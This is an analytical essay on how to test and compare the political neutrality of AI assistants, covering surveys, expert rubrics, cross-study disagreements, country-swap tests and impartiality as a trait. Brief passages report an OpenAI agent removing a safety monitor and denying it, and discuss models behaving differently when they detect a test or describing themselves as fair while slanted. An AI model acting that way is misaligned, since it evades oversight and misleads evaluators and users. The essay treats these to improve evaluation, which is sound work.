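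Partisans lose something when an assistant gives a balanced answer instead of taking their side, but the average loss was less than 10 per cent for both camps, which suggests that many people would tolerate a balanced assistant. The loss was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 per cent for conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent for liberals on cutting police budgets. Stray and colleagues think people objected to the other side's argument being included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

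When participants rated whether an answer was fair, the loss fell to 2 per cent or less. Stray and colleagues count this in favour of balanced answers, but it also means that people considered an answer that argued for their own side about as fair as a balanced one. A reader's judgment of fairness is therefore weak evidence when the answer agrees with the reader, so the test needs ratings from both sides.

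Someone must still decide which sides to survey. Stray and colleagues assumed two for each issue, but suggest that future researchers could identify the sides by grouping people with similar opinions. If a test allowed for four sides, any group that made up at least a quarter of the population and held similar enough views would be entitled to representation. This rule is easier to apply neutrally because it does not require judging the merit of a group's ideas, but it can leave out small groups that a policy affects severely.

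People can also approve of an answer that is inaccurate. Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values partly for this reason, and they expect each side to object to misleading arguments from the other. They leave it to later research to test whether these objections keep answers accurate. This check seems least likely to work when neither side has a reason to object. A model could win high and equal approval by leaving out facts that embarrass both sides, such as a study's finding that neither rent control nor the landlords' preferred policy had helped people find homes.

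### Experts' standards

Experts may notice an omission that both camps would welcome. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for the company Forum AI that uses experts' standards as its neutral point. Hall had worked on the study of perceived slant, and Jillian Fisher, another of the researchers, was first author on the proposal for approximating neutrality.

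They interviewed senior people from fields such as intelligence, journalism, law and economics about how they judge a model's answers. The experts converged on a flowchart that first sorts requests by type, because what counts as neutral depends on what the user asked for:

- If the user asks for one side's case, writing it well is neutral, and refusing is a failure.
- If the question contains a false or insulting premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting.
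- If the user asks what people ought to do, the model should present the positions in a balanced way and not steer the user towards one.
- If a model calls an issue nuanced, it has to explain what is complicated about it.

The flowchart also detects false equivalence between claims with strong and weak evidence, which could score well in a simple comparison of two answers. The result is either "approximate neutrality" or its absence. Goldfarb and colleagues chose this wording because they think no fixed rules can fully define neutrality, and they do not claim their definition is the only one or the best.

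To find out whether others could apply the standards, they had two further experts label about 160 answers independently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The experts reached 0.72, above the threshold of 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues had set. Since about 100 of the answers failed, an alpha of 0.72 corresponds to agreement on roughly 87 per cent of all the answers. Anthropic's graders agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, but by the same formula their alpha would be about 0.56 if each had passed 90 per cent. Raw percentages are therefore a poor basis for comparison, though the difference in alpha doesn't prove that the experts' standards are clearer, because the two tests use different tasks.

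The experts agreed less about which way the failed answers leaned, with an alpha of 0.65, just below the threshold. This is some evidence that people can tell that an answer isn't neutral more reliably than they can tell which way it leans, though the sample was small and the question had three possible answers instead of two.

A model then learned to apply the standards. Its verdicts matched the experts' final labels with an F1 score of 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. In 2025 Hall had said that AI could not yet accurately predict ordinary readers' perceptions. The new model instead predicts how trained experts apply a written procedure.

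Goldfarb and colleagues argue that companies cannot credibly grade their own models, just as they cannot credibly audit their own accounts. They also doubt that a capable model can grade well without expert guidance. They asked two AI coding agents to devise their own rubrics for the quality of sources, and these rubrics identified bad sources far less reliably than the expert-guided judge did. The judge's agreement with the experts, again corrected for chance, was 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. The comparison did not cover neutrality, so it gives only indirect reason to doubt the grading in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests.

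The experts' authority is open to question too. Forum AI recruited people of different political views, but a different panel might have set different standards, as Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge. When experts still disagreed about an answer after a larger group had discussed it, a majority vote decided, so the final label shows a clear pass or fail even though informed people were divided. Forum AI also keeps its questions secret, which has the same advantage and drawback as the undisclosed benchmarks in the GSA's draft clause.

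A pass-or-fail test can miss slight but consistent favouritism. A model could give a hundred answers about rent control that all lean slightly towards tenants, but never far enough to fail. The lean would go unrecorded, because Goldfarb and colleagues assess the direction of an answer only if it fails.

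## What would show that one model is more neutral than another

Someone choosing between two assistants wants to know which is more neutral, but both may have passed the same test. Anthropic's test of matching requests gave each model three scores, so evaluators can compare models by dominance, ranking one above another if it scores at least as well on all three and better on at least one.

### Ranking four models by dominance

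Anthropic published these scores in November 2025, and all four models date from that year. The example therefore illustrates a method for ranking models and should not be read as a current ranking.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged the other side | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0 |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

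If acknowledging the other side more often is better, then Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each dominate Llama 4, because they beat it on all three measures. None of the three dominates another. Opus 4.1 acknowledges the other side most often but refuses more than Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 has the best scores for even-handedness and refusals, but Sonnet 4.5 acknowledges the other side slightly more often.

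To rank those three models, evaluators must decide how much weight to give each measure. If they add the first two scores and subtract refusals, counting Grok's refusals as zero, Opus 4.1 gets 136, Grok 4 130 and Sonnet 4.5 126. If they leave out acknowledgments because these can spoil a persuasive essay, Grok 4 gets 96, Sonnet 4.5 91 and Opus 4.1 90. Opus 4.1 comes first only if acknowledgments count for more than half as much as each of the other measures.

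Dominance can easily change when scores are close. Anthropic first reported that Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the other side in 28 per cent of its answers, then corrected the figure to 35 per cent eleven days later. With the original figure, Grok 4 would have dominated Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4.5 would not have dominated Llama 4, so the correction changed two of the six comparisons. Anthropic also warns that scores may vary between runs by somewhat more than its confidence intervals suggest, so evaluators should probably treat a one-point lead as a tie. If they did, Grok 4 would again dominate Sonnet 4.5.

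### Opposite verdicts on GPT

In June 2026 the Washington Post published *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a test of the models behind several chatbots. Schaul took the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived slant, asked for answers of at most 30 words and classified the arguments by hand. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, for example endorsing higher taxes on the wealthy and a single public health insurer. It gave only right-leaning arguments once. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers.

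Four months later, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced nearly the opposite result for GPT. Its *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes GPT's texts as mostly neutral and balanced, and names Grok as the exception. The announcement is based on *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), by Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues. Before Sweden's election in September, they gave six models 77 writing tasks on each of 107 political issues, such as whether to adopt the euro. They worded each request in a neutral, a positive and a negative form, which produced 148,302 texts in Swedish.

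The table compares the results for four models. The names of the model versions in the Post's test come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. The last two columns count the issues on which at least half of a model's responses to neutral requests were balanced and those on which at least half argued only for the proposal.

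| Model | Washington Post | Version in Sweden | Mostly balanced | Mostly one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.5: 80% only left-leaning | GPT Chat Latest | 77 issues | 2 issues |
| Gemini | 3.1 Pro: over 90% both sides | 2.5 Pro | 43 issues | 27 issues |
| Claude | Opus 4.8: 57% both sides, 43% only left-leaning | Sonnet 4.6 | 31 issues | 21 issues |
| Grok | 4.3: most right-leaning answers, but more left-leaning ones | 4.3 | 9 issues | 50 issues |

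Gemini looks much more balanced than GPT in the Post's test but less balanced in the Swedish one. At least four differences between the tests could explain this.

Grok is the only model that was definitely the same version in both tests. Companies also replace models quickly. The Swedish researchers collected their texts between 30 July and 12 August, using a GPT version from May. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT got a new default model on 6 August. Many Swedes who consulted ChatGPT just before the election were therefore probably using a model the researchers had not tested.

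A thirty-word limit leaves little room for two sides, and an Anthropic spokesperson objected that Claude normally has more space for context. But Gemini usually fit both sides in, so the limit cannot fully explain one-sided answers. The Swedish prompts had a different problem. In the researchers' example, the "neutral" request is for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that argues only for the euro is doing what the user asked, while one that writes a balanced essay is partly ignoring the request.

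The results suggest that this wording had an effect. No model argued mostly against the proposal on any of the 107 issues. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. People who want the first change rarely want the second, so the models may have argued for whichever proposal the request contained.

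Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, tested this kind of effect directly by comparing prompts that insert a topic into a fixed template, as in the Swedish study, with prompts another model wrote to resemble real users' requests. With neutral requests, GPT-5.4 mini's answers were on average 0.48 points from the centre of a similar scale with templates, but only 0.07 with the more realistic prompts. His topics were different from the Swedish study's, so subtracting the gap between these two figures would not correct the Swedish scores.

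A Swedish study found that all six models it tested came closest to the Social Democrats, the country's largest party, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable. An earlier study with a similar design found that every model it tested leaned towards the Democrats in the United States. Answers that sound left-wing to Americans may be uncontroversial in Sweden, which already has tax-funded health care.

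Closeness to a party is also a poor measure of lean. The researchers scored each party's positions as −2, −1, 1 or 2. A perfectly balanced model would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions. It would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, even though it favoured none of them.

Which model is more neutral depends on how neutrality is defined. The Post counted an answer as neutral only if it contained arguments from both left and right. The Swedish researchers asked whether a text was balanced between supporting and opposing a proposal, whichever side of politics the proposal came from. They also compared the models' average positions with the parties'. Grok's texts were the least balanced, but its average position was almost exactly as close to the Moderates, who lead the right-wing bloc, as to the Social Democrats,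 who lead the left. Claude was 0.12 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Moderates, so by this measure Grok was more neutral between the two main parties.

Grok stood out in Sweden partly because its pattern of positions differed from the other models', especially on migration, crime and gender. This difference does not show that Grok was less neutral, because the other models could share a slant. Bruinsma and colleagues also used only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the texts, and had not finished checking its labels against human labels.

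### Swapping the countries in a conflict

Neutrality between parties is only one kind of political neutrality. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat countries at war alike. It described an invented event, such as one country's forces committing a war crime against another, then swapped the countries' names. The models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or defend one of the countries. Equal treatment is the right standard here because the facts are invented and differ only in the countries' names.

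Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each of 5,600 pairs. It scored how much they differed in loaded language, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame, each from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 15. Because long answers always differ somewhat, the researchers also tested control pairs of fictional countries, or of real countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than the control pairs. The order of the models depends on whether evaluators subtract the control score:

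| Model | Conflict or tension | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, gave less even answers than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, but much of that unevenness was general inconsistency. The country names affected Qwen's answers more. The first column is more relevant to someone who wants reliable legal analysis, and the last to someone looking for political favouritism.

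The larger GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score in conflicts, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions of a request. The smaller Qwen model, by contrast, rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22 per cent of pairs, for example by calling the events factually wrong. Its score fell from 4.96 to 3.27 when Abboud and colleagues left out pairs with refusals or rejected premises.

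### What a credible claim needs

The claim that one model is more neutral than another is easiest to accept when the model scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one, by more than the margin of error. Otherwise, the evaluator should publish the separate scores and the weights used to combine them, preferably choosing the weights before seeing the results. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) mentions a study that combined four ways of measuring bias into a single ranking. Readers can use such a ranking only if they know how much each method counted.

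The ranking of the models should also stay the same when the wording, language or country changes. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models the Political Compass Test in 300 configurations each, and found that instructions, language and answer format all significantly affected the scores. But Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites research in which differences between models accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in scores and phrasing for under 2 per cent. The findings are compatible if a change of wording moves most models in the same direction, in which case the ranking can be reliable even though the scores are not.

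Stability across countries is harder to achieve. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which found leading chatbots far more likely to criticise leaders of democracies than authoritarian ones. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still have this fault.

Evaluators should also check whether the result holds for real users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 Americans ask election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, both with and without memory of earlier conversations. Memory moved answers towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift is small for one answer, but a test without memory would miss it.

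A model can be stable without being neutral. Barmettler asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, and Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of them, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. It was consistent because it opposed change, which favours people who prefer the status quo. A score near the centre can also mislead. Debevc and colleagues point out that random answers to the Political Compass Test average out at the centre, so a weak model can look moderate.

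This is one reason to look for agreement between tests with different neutral points. Barmettler found that models leaned left on a policy questionnaire but agreed most with centrist parties on the referendums, and a model's position on one did not predict its position on the other. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used parliamentary votes as its reference and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies. Two tests can still share a fault, so their agreement is most convincing when they also differ in their questions and judges.

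Judges should come from opposing sides of the dispute. Schaul's classifications matched a model's in 98 per cent of cases, which shows that someone else could apply his categories, but not that conservatives and liberals would both accept them. Chalkidis used three judge models from China, Europe and the United States, and the Algorithms+Elections Project used one each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Using models from rival companies is better than using a single judge, but it does not replace using people who disagree about the issue.

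Judges do not need to agree on exact scores to compare models' neutrality. When a second model judged the answers about international conflicts, its scores were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's, but it ranked the seven models in nearly the same order.

Independence from the developer matters because a company can choose the test its own model does best on. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed in much the same sense that its test measures. But Anthropic's results are more credible than this suggests, because it reported that Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude. The Washington Post also published results that made OpenAI look bad, despite having a content partnership with OpenAI. Independence is not enough, though. OpenAI said it could not replicate the Post's findings, and outsiders need the prompts and code to decide whom to believe. Anthropic and the Post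 have both published theirs.

Publishing a test makes it easier for developers to train their models on it. Even a model that hasn't seen the exact questions may recognise a test. When Chalkidis asked people and models which prompts a real user might have typed, both ranked the templates last, the models more sharply. He did not show that models answer differently when they recognise a test.

An evaluator could publish the method and old questions but keep new questions secret until after the test. If a model scored 98 on the published questions and 85 on equally difficult new ones, its developer probably trained it to do well on the published ones, and only the 85 should count in a comparison.

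### Which comparisons survive

No comparison here meets every requirement, but Claude was more neutral than Llama by two different standards. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 outscored Llama 4 in Anthropic's test. In Stray and colleagues' survey, conservatives approved of Claude's answers more than Llama's, while liberals approved of both equally. Anthropic designed the first test, but the second result came from independent researchers who surveyed ordinary people on both sides. The size of Claude's lead in Anthropic's test is less certain, because it changed when GPT-5 did the grading.

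There is also good evidence that Gemini has been more neutral than GPT on American political questions. In 2025, Gemini did better than GPT in the study of perceived slant and in Anthropic's test. In Stray and colleagues' survey, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' approval was slightly smaller for Gemini. The Post's test is consistent with these results. The tests used different neutral points and judges, but each covered only particular versions of the models.

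The Swedish evidence does not support the same claim, because GPT's texts were balanced on far more issues than Gemini's. It does not establish the reverse either, because the requests often invited a one-sided text and the researchers tested an older version of Gemini. In Switzerland, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98 per cent of the referendum questions in Barmettler's main test, which left almost nothing to compare.

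For international conflicts, Google's Gemma-4-31B was more even-handed than Qwen3.5-122B. Country names had less effect on its answers (the difference from the control pairs was 0.50 for Gemma and 2.11 for Qwen), and its answers were also more even overall. Gemma therefore ranks as more even-handed whether or not evaluators subtract the control score, but this comparison comes from a single study.

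Being further right than other models does not make a model more or less neutral. Grok 4.3 was to the right of most other leading models in the Post's test and, on several issues, in the Swedish study. This result may not apply to other versions, since readers in 2025 saw its predecessors as left-leaning. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also found that Grok was the only chatbot that had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

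Whether Grok is more neutral than GPT depends on how the models are used. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the research group Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 American elections. When the models chose a candidate from a major party, GPT picked the Democrat 97 per cent of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92 per cent of the time. Convovo then turned off web search and listed the candidates. In 441 of the elections, Grok refused all three times it was asked, while GPT did so in only 43. The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined the original question. A voter using the apps would therefore see no difference between them on that question, but a company building a product on the models would get either two models that favour opposite parties or one that favours a party and one that mostly refuses, depending on how it set them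 up.

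## Impartiality as a trait of character or a property of answers

In Convovo's election test, the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to name a candidate, although the models behind them favoured opposite parties. Both products count as neutral on this question if neutrality is a pattern in the apps' answers, but neither does if it is a matter of the disposition that produces those answers.

### Officials who have opinions

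People usually judge an official's impartiality by her disposition. They can still call a judge impartial if she voted for the party that passed the law in front of her, because they expect her to rule against the side she prefers when the law requires it. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Conceptions of Judicial Impartiality in Theory and Practice* (2021) cites a saying attributed to Socrates that a judge should hear courteously, answer wisely, consider soberly and decide impartially. All four duties concern how the judge works rather than how often each side wins.

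An impartial judge can have a lopsided record. If landlords in her town bring weak cases, tenants may win 80 out of 100. A judge who kept a tally and found for whichever side was behind would have an even record but would wrong many people.

British civil servants must serve governments of any party equally well. An official might write a speech against rent control for a Conservative minister in June and, after an election, a speech in favour of it for a Labour minister in August. Nobody who read only the June speech could tell whether she was impartial or a Conservative. She is impartial because she would serve a minister of another party equally well, even if the government never changes.

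An assistant is in the position of a judge when someone asks whether rent control reduced housing construction, and of a civil servant when a campaign asks it to write a leaflet.

Nobody can observe a judge's disposition directly, so English courts ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would see a real possibility of bias. The House of Lords adopted this test in *Porter v Magill*, replacing an earlier one that asked about a "real danger" of bias. The facts can include the judge's shares in a company that is a party to the case, and the other party can object before she decides anything. The comparable facts about a model are its training text, the instructions given to its raters and the interests of whoever paid for it. These are weaker evidence of bias than the shares, because a developer can correct for a biased input, but an observer can start with them.

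### Why a trait leaves room to grow

Sarah Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, discusses ideals about how to be, such as being a good friend, parent or citizen. People commit themselves to being *good enough* in each of these ways, and the commitment applies to what they do now. A daughter whose mother is ill fails by her own standard if she makes no real effort to help. Yet it is always possible to realise the ideal more fully. Someone can therefore hold an ideal they will never completely realise and still know that they fell short of it on a particular occasion.

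Buss also argues that everyone's conception of such an ideal is provisional. A mother whose idea of good parenting seems to imply letting her daughter wear pyjamas to school can ask whether a good mother would really do that. The question makes sense because her idea of a good mother only stands in for whatever being one truly involves. Buss contrasts her with mushroom hunters, who cannot sensibly wonder whether the quarry they have settled on is really foxes.

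A test of answers sets a standard that can be fully met. Suppose a pair of opposing essays passes if their lengths differ by less than a tenth and each cites three sources. Once a pair passes, the test gives nobody a reason to improve it. A model's overall score can still rise, say from 94 pairs in 100 to 97, but it has a maximum, and the newest models are already close to it on Anthropic's test. A fair-minded official can keep becoming fairer without ever reaching a maximum. She may discover at sixty, for example, that she has always been less patient with people who express themselves badly.

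The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because testers can ask whether their test captures fairness and then rewrite it. In doing so, they rely on an idea of fairness that is not in the test, so the testers themselves have an ideal in Buss's sense. She warns that an apparent gain in insight may be a step in the wrong direction, and a revised test may likewise be worse than the old one.

Buss's account also suggests why a trait might cover more cases than a rule. An ideal that someone has made their own usually affects which facts they see as reasons, rather than being one of the considerations they reason about. A person whose wife is drowning sees that as a reason to jump in, while what philosophers call a "normative fetishist" would first have to consult a principle about drowning wives. Buss likens the fetishist to someone who cannot see that one line is longer than another and has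 to measure both. Measuring gives the right answer, but only if a ruler is available. Similarly, an official who is bothered by missing arguments will notice one even in the minutes of a parks meeting, where an official with a checklist for political documents may not think to use it. The checklist can't be complete either, since, as Buss points out, nobody can spell out what a good friend would do in every possible circumstance.

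None of this guarantees that an ideal is good. Buss allows that somebody could have the ideal of being a good enough hit woman. Similarly, a zealot could be sincere about fairness but have a warped idea of what it requires.

### Two models that separate the trait from the answers

An assistant might be built on a model that leans 10 points towards tenants whenever housing comes up, and its developer might add a filter that recognises political requests and rewrites the answers until they are even. If the filter catches 98 per cent of the requests in a published test, the average slant there is 0.2 points. In ordinary use, people ask the assistant to summarise a residents' meeting or invent a villain for a short story. If the filter catches only 60 per cent of the requests in which the lean could appear, the average slant is 4 points, twenty times the test result.

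Users who get a filtered answer have lost nothing, and the partisan model underneath is not in itself a reason to call the product partial. A judge who knows that she sympathizes with tenants, and rereads the landlords' evidence to compensate, is impartial, perhaps more dependably so than a colleague who has never noticed any bias of his own. If the filter caught everything, the model and filter together would help all parties by the same standards. The model's lean matters because the filter misses some requests, and because another company may build on the model without the filter.

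A fair-minded model might face a dispute in which nine sound studies support the tenants' claim that an earlier law kept elderly people in their homes, and two support the landlords' claim that it reduced building. A grader who checks only whether both sides get equally strong answers will mark this model down for giving the tenants the stronger one, and rank it below the filtered model.

But "the evidence is uneven" is also what a partisan would say. An evaluator can separate the two explanations by inventing a set of studies and running the test twice, the second time changing the studies so that the stronger ones favour the other side. Suppose the tenants' answer is better by 6 points in the first run and the landlords' by 2 in the second. If the evidence contributes *e* and the model's own lean contributes *d*, and the two simply add up, then:

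*e* + *d* = 6 and −*e* + *d* = −2, so *d* = 2 and *e* = 4

The table applies the same sum to three invented models. A positive gap means that the tenants got the better answer.

| Model | Gap when the studies favour tenants | Gap when they favour landlords | Response to evidence (*e*) | Lean (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-minded | +4 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Partisan | +6 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Filtered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

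The fair-minded model gives uneven answers but has no lean. The filtered model has no measurable lean either, but its answers don't respond to the evidence at all, which is a serious fault in an assistant people consult about facts. The sum of lean and evidence is only a rough guide if the two interact, as they would in a model that discounted only the studies that went against its lean. Even then, two gaps of different sizes show that the model treated equally good studies differently depending on whom they helped.

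### What Anthropic and OpenAI treat as basic

Anthropic describes part of its training method in terms of character. Since early 2024, it has used reinforcement learning to reward responses that better match a set of traits written in the first person. One trait is to try to discuss politics "as objectively and fairly as possible" and to avoid strong partisan stances where reasonable people disagree. Another is to respect traditional values as well as progressive ones. A third is the kind of professional reticence people in public-facing jobs might show. On subjects such as abortion and gun control, the model provides information and different perspectives because it is not its "place to offer an opinion".

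The first of these statements describes a disposition, but Anthropic also includes the wish that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, which is a property of its answers. Some of the traits are in tension with the behaviour Anthropic says it wants. One rules out rhetoric that people could use for political advertising or propaganda, but the list of ideal behaviours includes making the best case for most viewpoints on request, and a good persuasive essay can easily become an advertisement. Another trait has the model inform people without challenging their beliefs, which is hard to combine with accuracy when a user believes something false. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

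The company also uses Claude's system prompt to list the behaviours it wants, an approach closer to a checklist, and says that this is not foolproof. Businesses that build on Claude don't have to follow those standards and can set it up to reflect their own views.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness to intent is the foundation. Objectivity is a default that users and developers can override only by explicitly asking for a particular perspective. The model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

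This makes objectivity one of the stronger defaults. The earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), explains that hints can override a weak default, but only an explicit request can override a stronger one. A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, has implicitly permitted swearing. If a user's saved conversations show that she volunteers for a tenants' union, the model may use them to guess how much she knows about housing law, but not to decide which side to take.

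According to the 2025 version, a written default on politics is useful even if a model could work out the right approach from general principles, because doing so on the fly is impractical and makes models less predictable. Predictability is the best argument for rules over traits. A user can check an answer against a published rule, but there is more room to dispute whether a model complied with "be fair-minded."

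In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary comparing the new Model Spec with the old, Mowshowitz (2026) sees a widening contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic. In his view, OpenAI's values remain rules of action, while Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, emphasises character and virtue. OpenAI removed passages about loving humanity and being curious when it cut back its style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

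The companies differ less than this contrast implies, though. One reason OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives for the change is that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, which is much of what people want from character. An assistant that takes a side on request can also still be impartial. If GPT argues as readily and as well for landlords as for tenants, it does what the civil servant did in June and August.

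The approaches differ more when nobody has mentioned politics. Suppose someone asks an assistant to list speakers for a residents' forum. Anthropic's approach relies on Claude carrying over the fairness it learned in political discussions to a task that looks like event planning. Under OpenAI's, the model has to work out what the organiser wants, and an organiser who has never thought about balance may have no preference about it. Either approach could produce a good list, and only a test would show which does so more often.

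### Whether a model can have a character

The word "character" may not suit a model. The people Buss describes can wonder whether they are living up to their ideals, and we need not assume that a model does. But a model can still be disposed to treat opposing parties alike, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Such a disposition is weaker than character, but it is enough for the impartiality of a judge or civil servant, which consists in what they would do.

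A model does not normally change from one conversation to the next, so it cannot come to understand fairness better over a career. Its developers can, and they can train the next model accordingly. An ideal of character for models is therefore better understood as an ideal for the people who make them. A company that wrote a list of traits in 2024 and never revisited it would be treating the ideal as a fixed test.

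Training also complicates the distinction. Reinforcement learning rewards responses, so a developer who wants a trait has to teach it through answers. Two companies could reward the same answers, one hoping for a fair-minded model and the other for a high score, and end up with identical models. Their intentions matter only if they change what the companies reward or which failures the companies look for.

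A more practical objection is that traits are harder to audit. A contracting officer can check directly whether two leaflets match, but she can test a disposition only indirectly, by drawing tasks at random from ordinary work and running each one in two versions, for opposing sides. If the model slips in 2 per cent of such tasks, a sample of 100 will include at least one slip 87 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 almost always will. If it slips in 1 task in 1,000, a sample of 300 will include a slip only about 26 per cent of the time. Auditing a disposition therefore takes more work than marking a fixed set of questions and can't rule out rare faults, but the evidence is still a set of answers that anyone can read.

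A model that claims to be fair may still be slanted. Training may teach it to describe itself as fair without changing anything else, so its description is almost no evidence that it is fair. Models are also sometimes untruthful about what they have done. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, recalls that a week before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

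Reticence makes this problem worse. A developer who rewards a model for answers that nobody could identify as liberal or conservative may remove the signs an auditor would look for and leave the political lean in place. Judges declare their shareholdings so that the parties can object, and a judge who learned never to mention them would be no more impartial. There is still a good reason for reticence, since an assistant with millions of users could sway many of them by announcing its opinions. But an assistant does not show that it is fair by withholding its opinions, just as a reporter does not by claiming to have none.

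### What would reveal a disposition

One source of evidence is how a model responds to slanted questions. OpenAI holds that a model's objectivity should not vary with the slant of the question. The model may pick up the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same. Someone furious with landlords and someone furious with tenants could get differently worded replies, but both should learn the same things about rent control. The company says that calm or mildly slanted questions are typical of real use. Its 2025 models did worse on charged questions, so testing them only on typical ones would have made them look more consistent than they were.

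In long conversations, users apply pressure more slowly, and Anthropic's test of matching requests does not cover this because it stops after one reply. An evaluator could run two thirty-turn conversations from the same script, with one simulated user arguing for tenants and the other for landlords. If the first ends with answers 3 points towards tenants and the second 3 points towards landlords, the model has no partisan lean but gives way to whoever is talking. If the results are 5 points towards tenants and 1 towards landlords, the same arithmetic as before gives a lean of 2 towards tenants and a tendency to give way by 3. Like a judge who always agrees with the last lawyer to speak, a model that gives way equally to everybody treats them alike, but this is a poor kind of impartiality.

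Tasks that nobody has labelled political are harder for a filter to catch. OpenAI's test includes some everyday questions of this kind, such as whether young mothers are happy. An evaluator could also examine choices that are incidental to a task, such as who the villains are in a hundred short stories about a block of flats. If 70 are landlords and 5 are tenants, the model may be partisan, or it may only be reproducing how often landlords are villains in its training fiction. Asking for stories about farmers or sailors would help show whether the model makes whoever has power the villain.

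The last kind of evidence is how a model behaves when it has no sign that it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road. Evaluators can run a similar check on an assistant by sending it the same request twice, once as an obvious test question and once within an ordinary task, and comparing the answers.

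The new Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task shows signs of being a simulation or an evaluation. He finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects. The same principle would suit political answers, since a model that is even-handed only in tests is of little use to voters.

If the two sets of answers differ, the evaluator has good evidence that the test score overstated the model's impartiality. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the score was accurate, because the model may have recognised the disguised question as a test too. To rule that out, the evaluator needs requests from people who really wanted the answers, and usually only the company has those.
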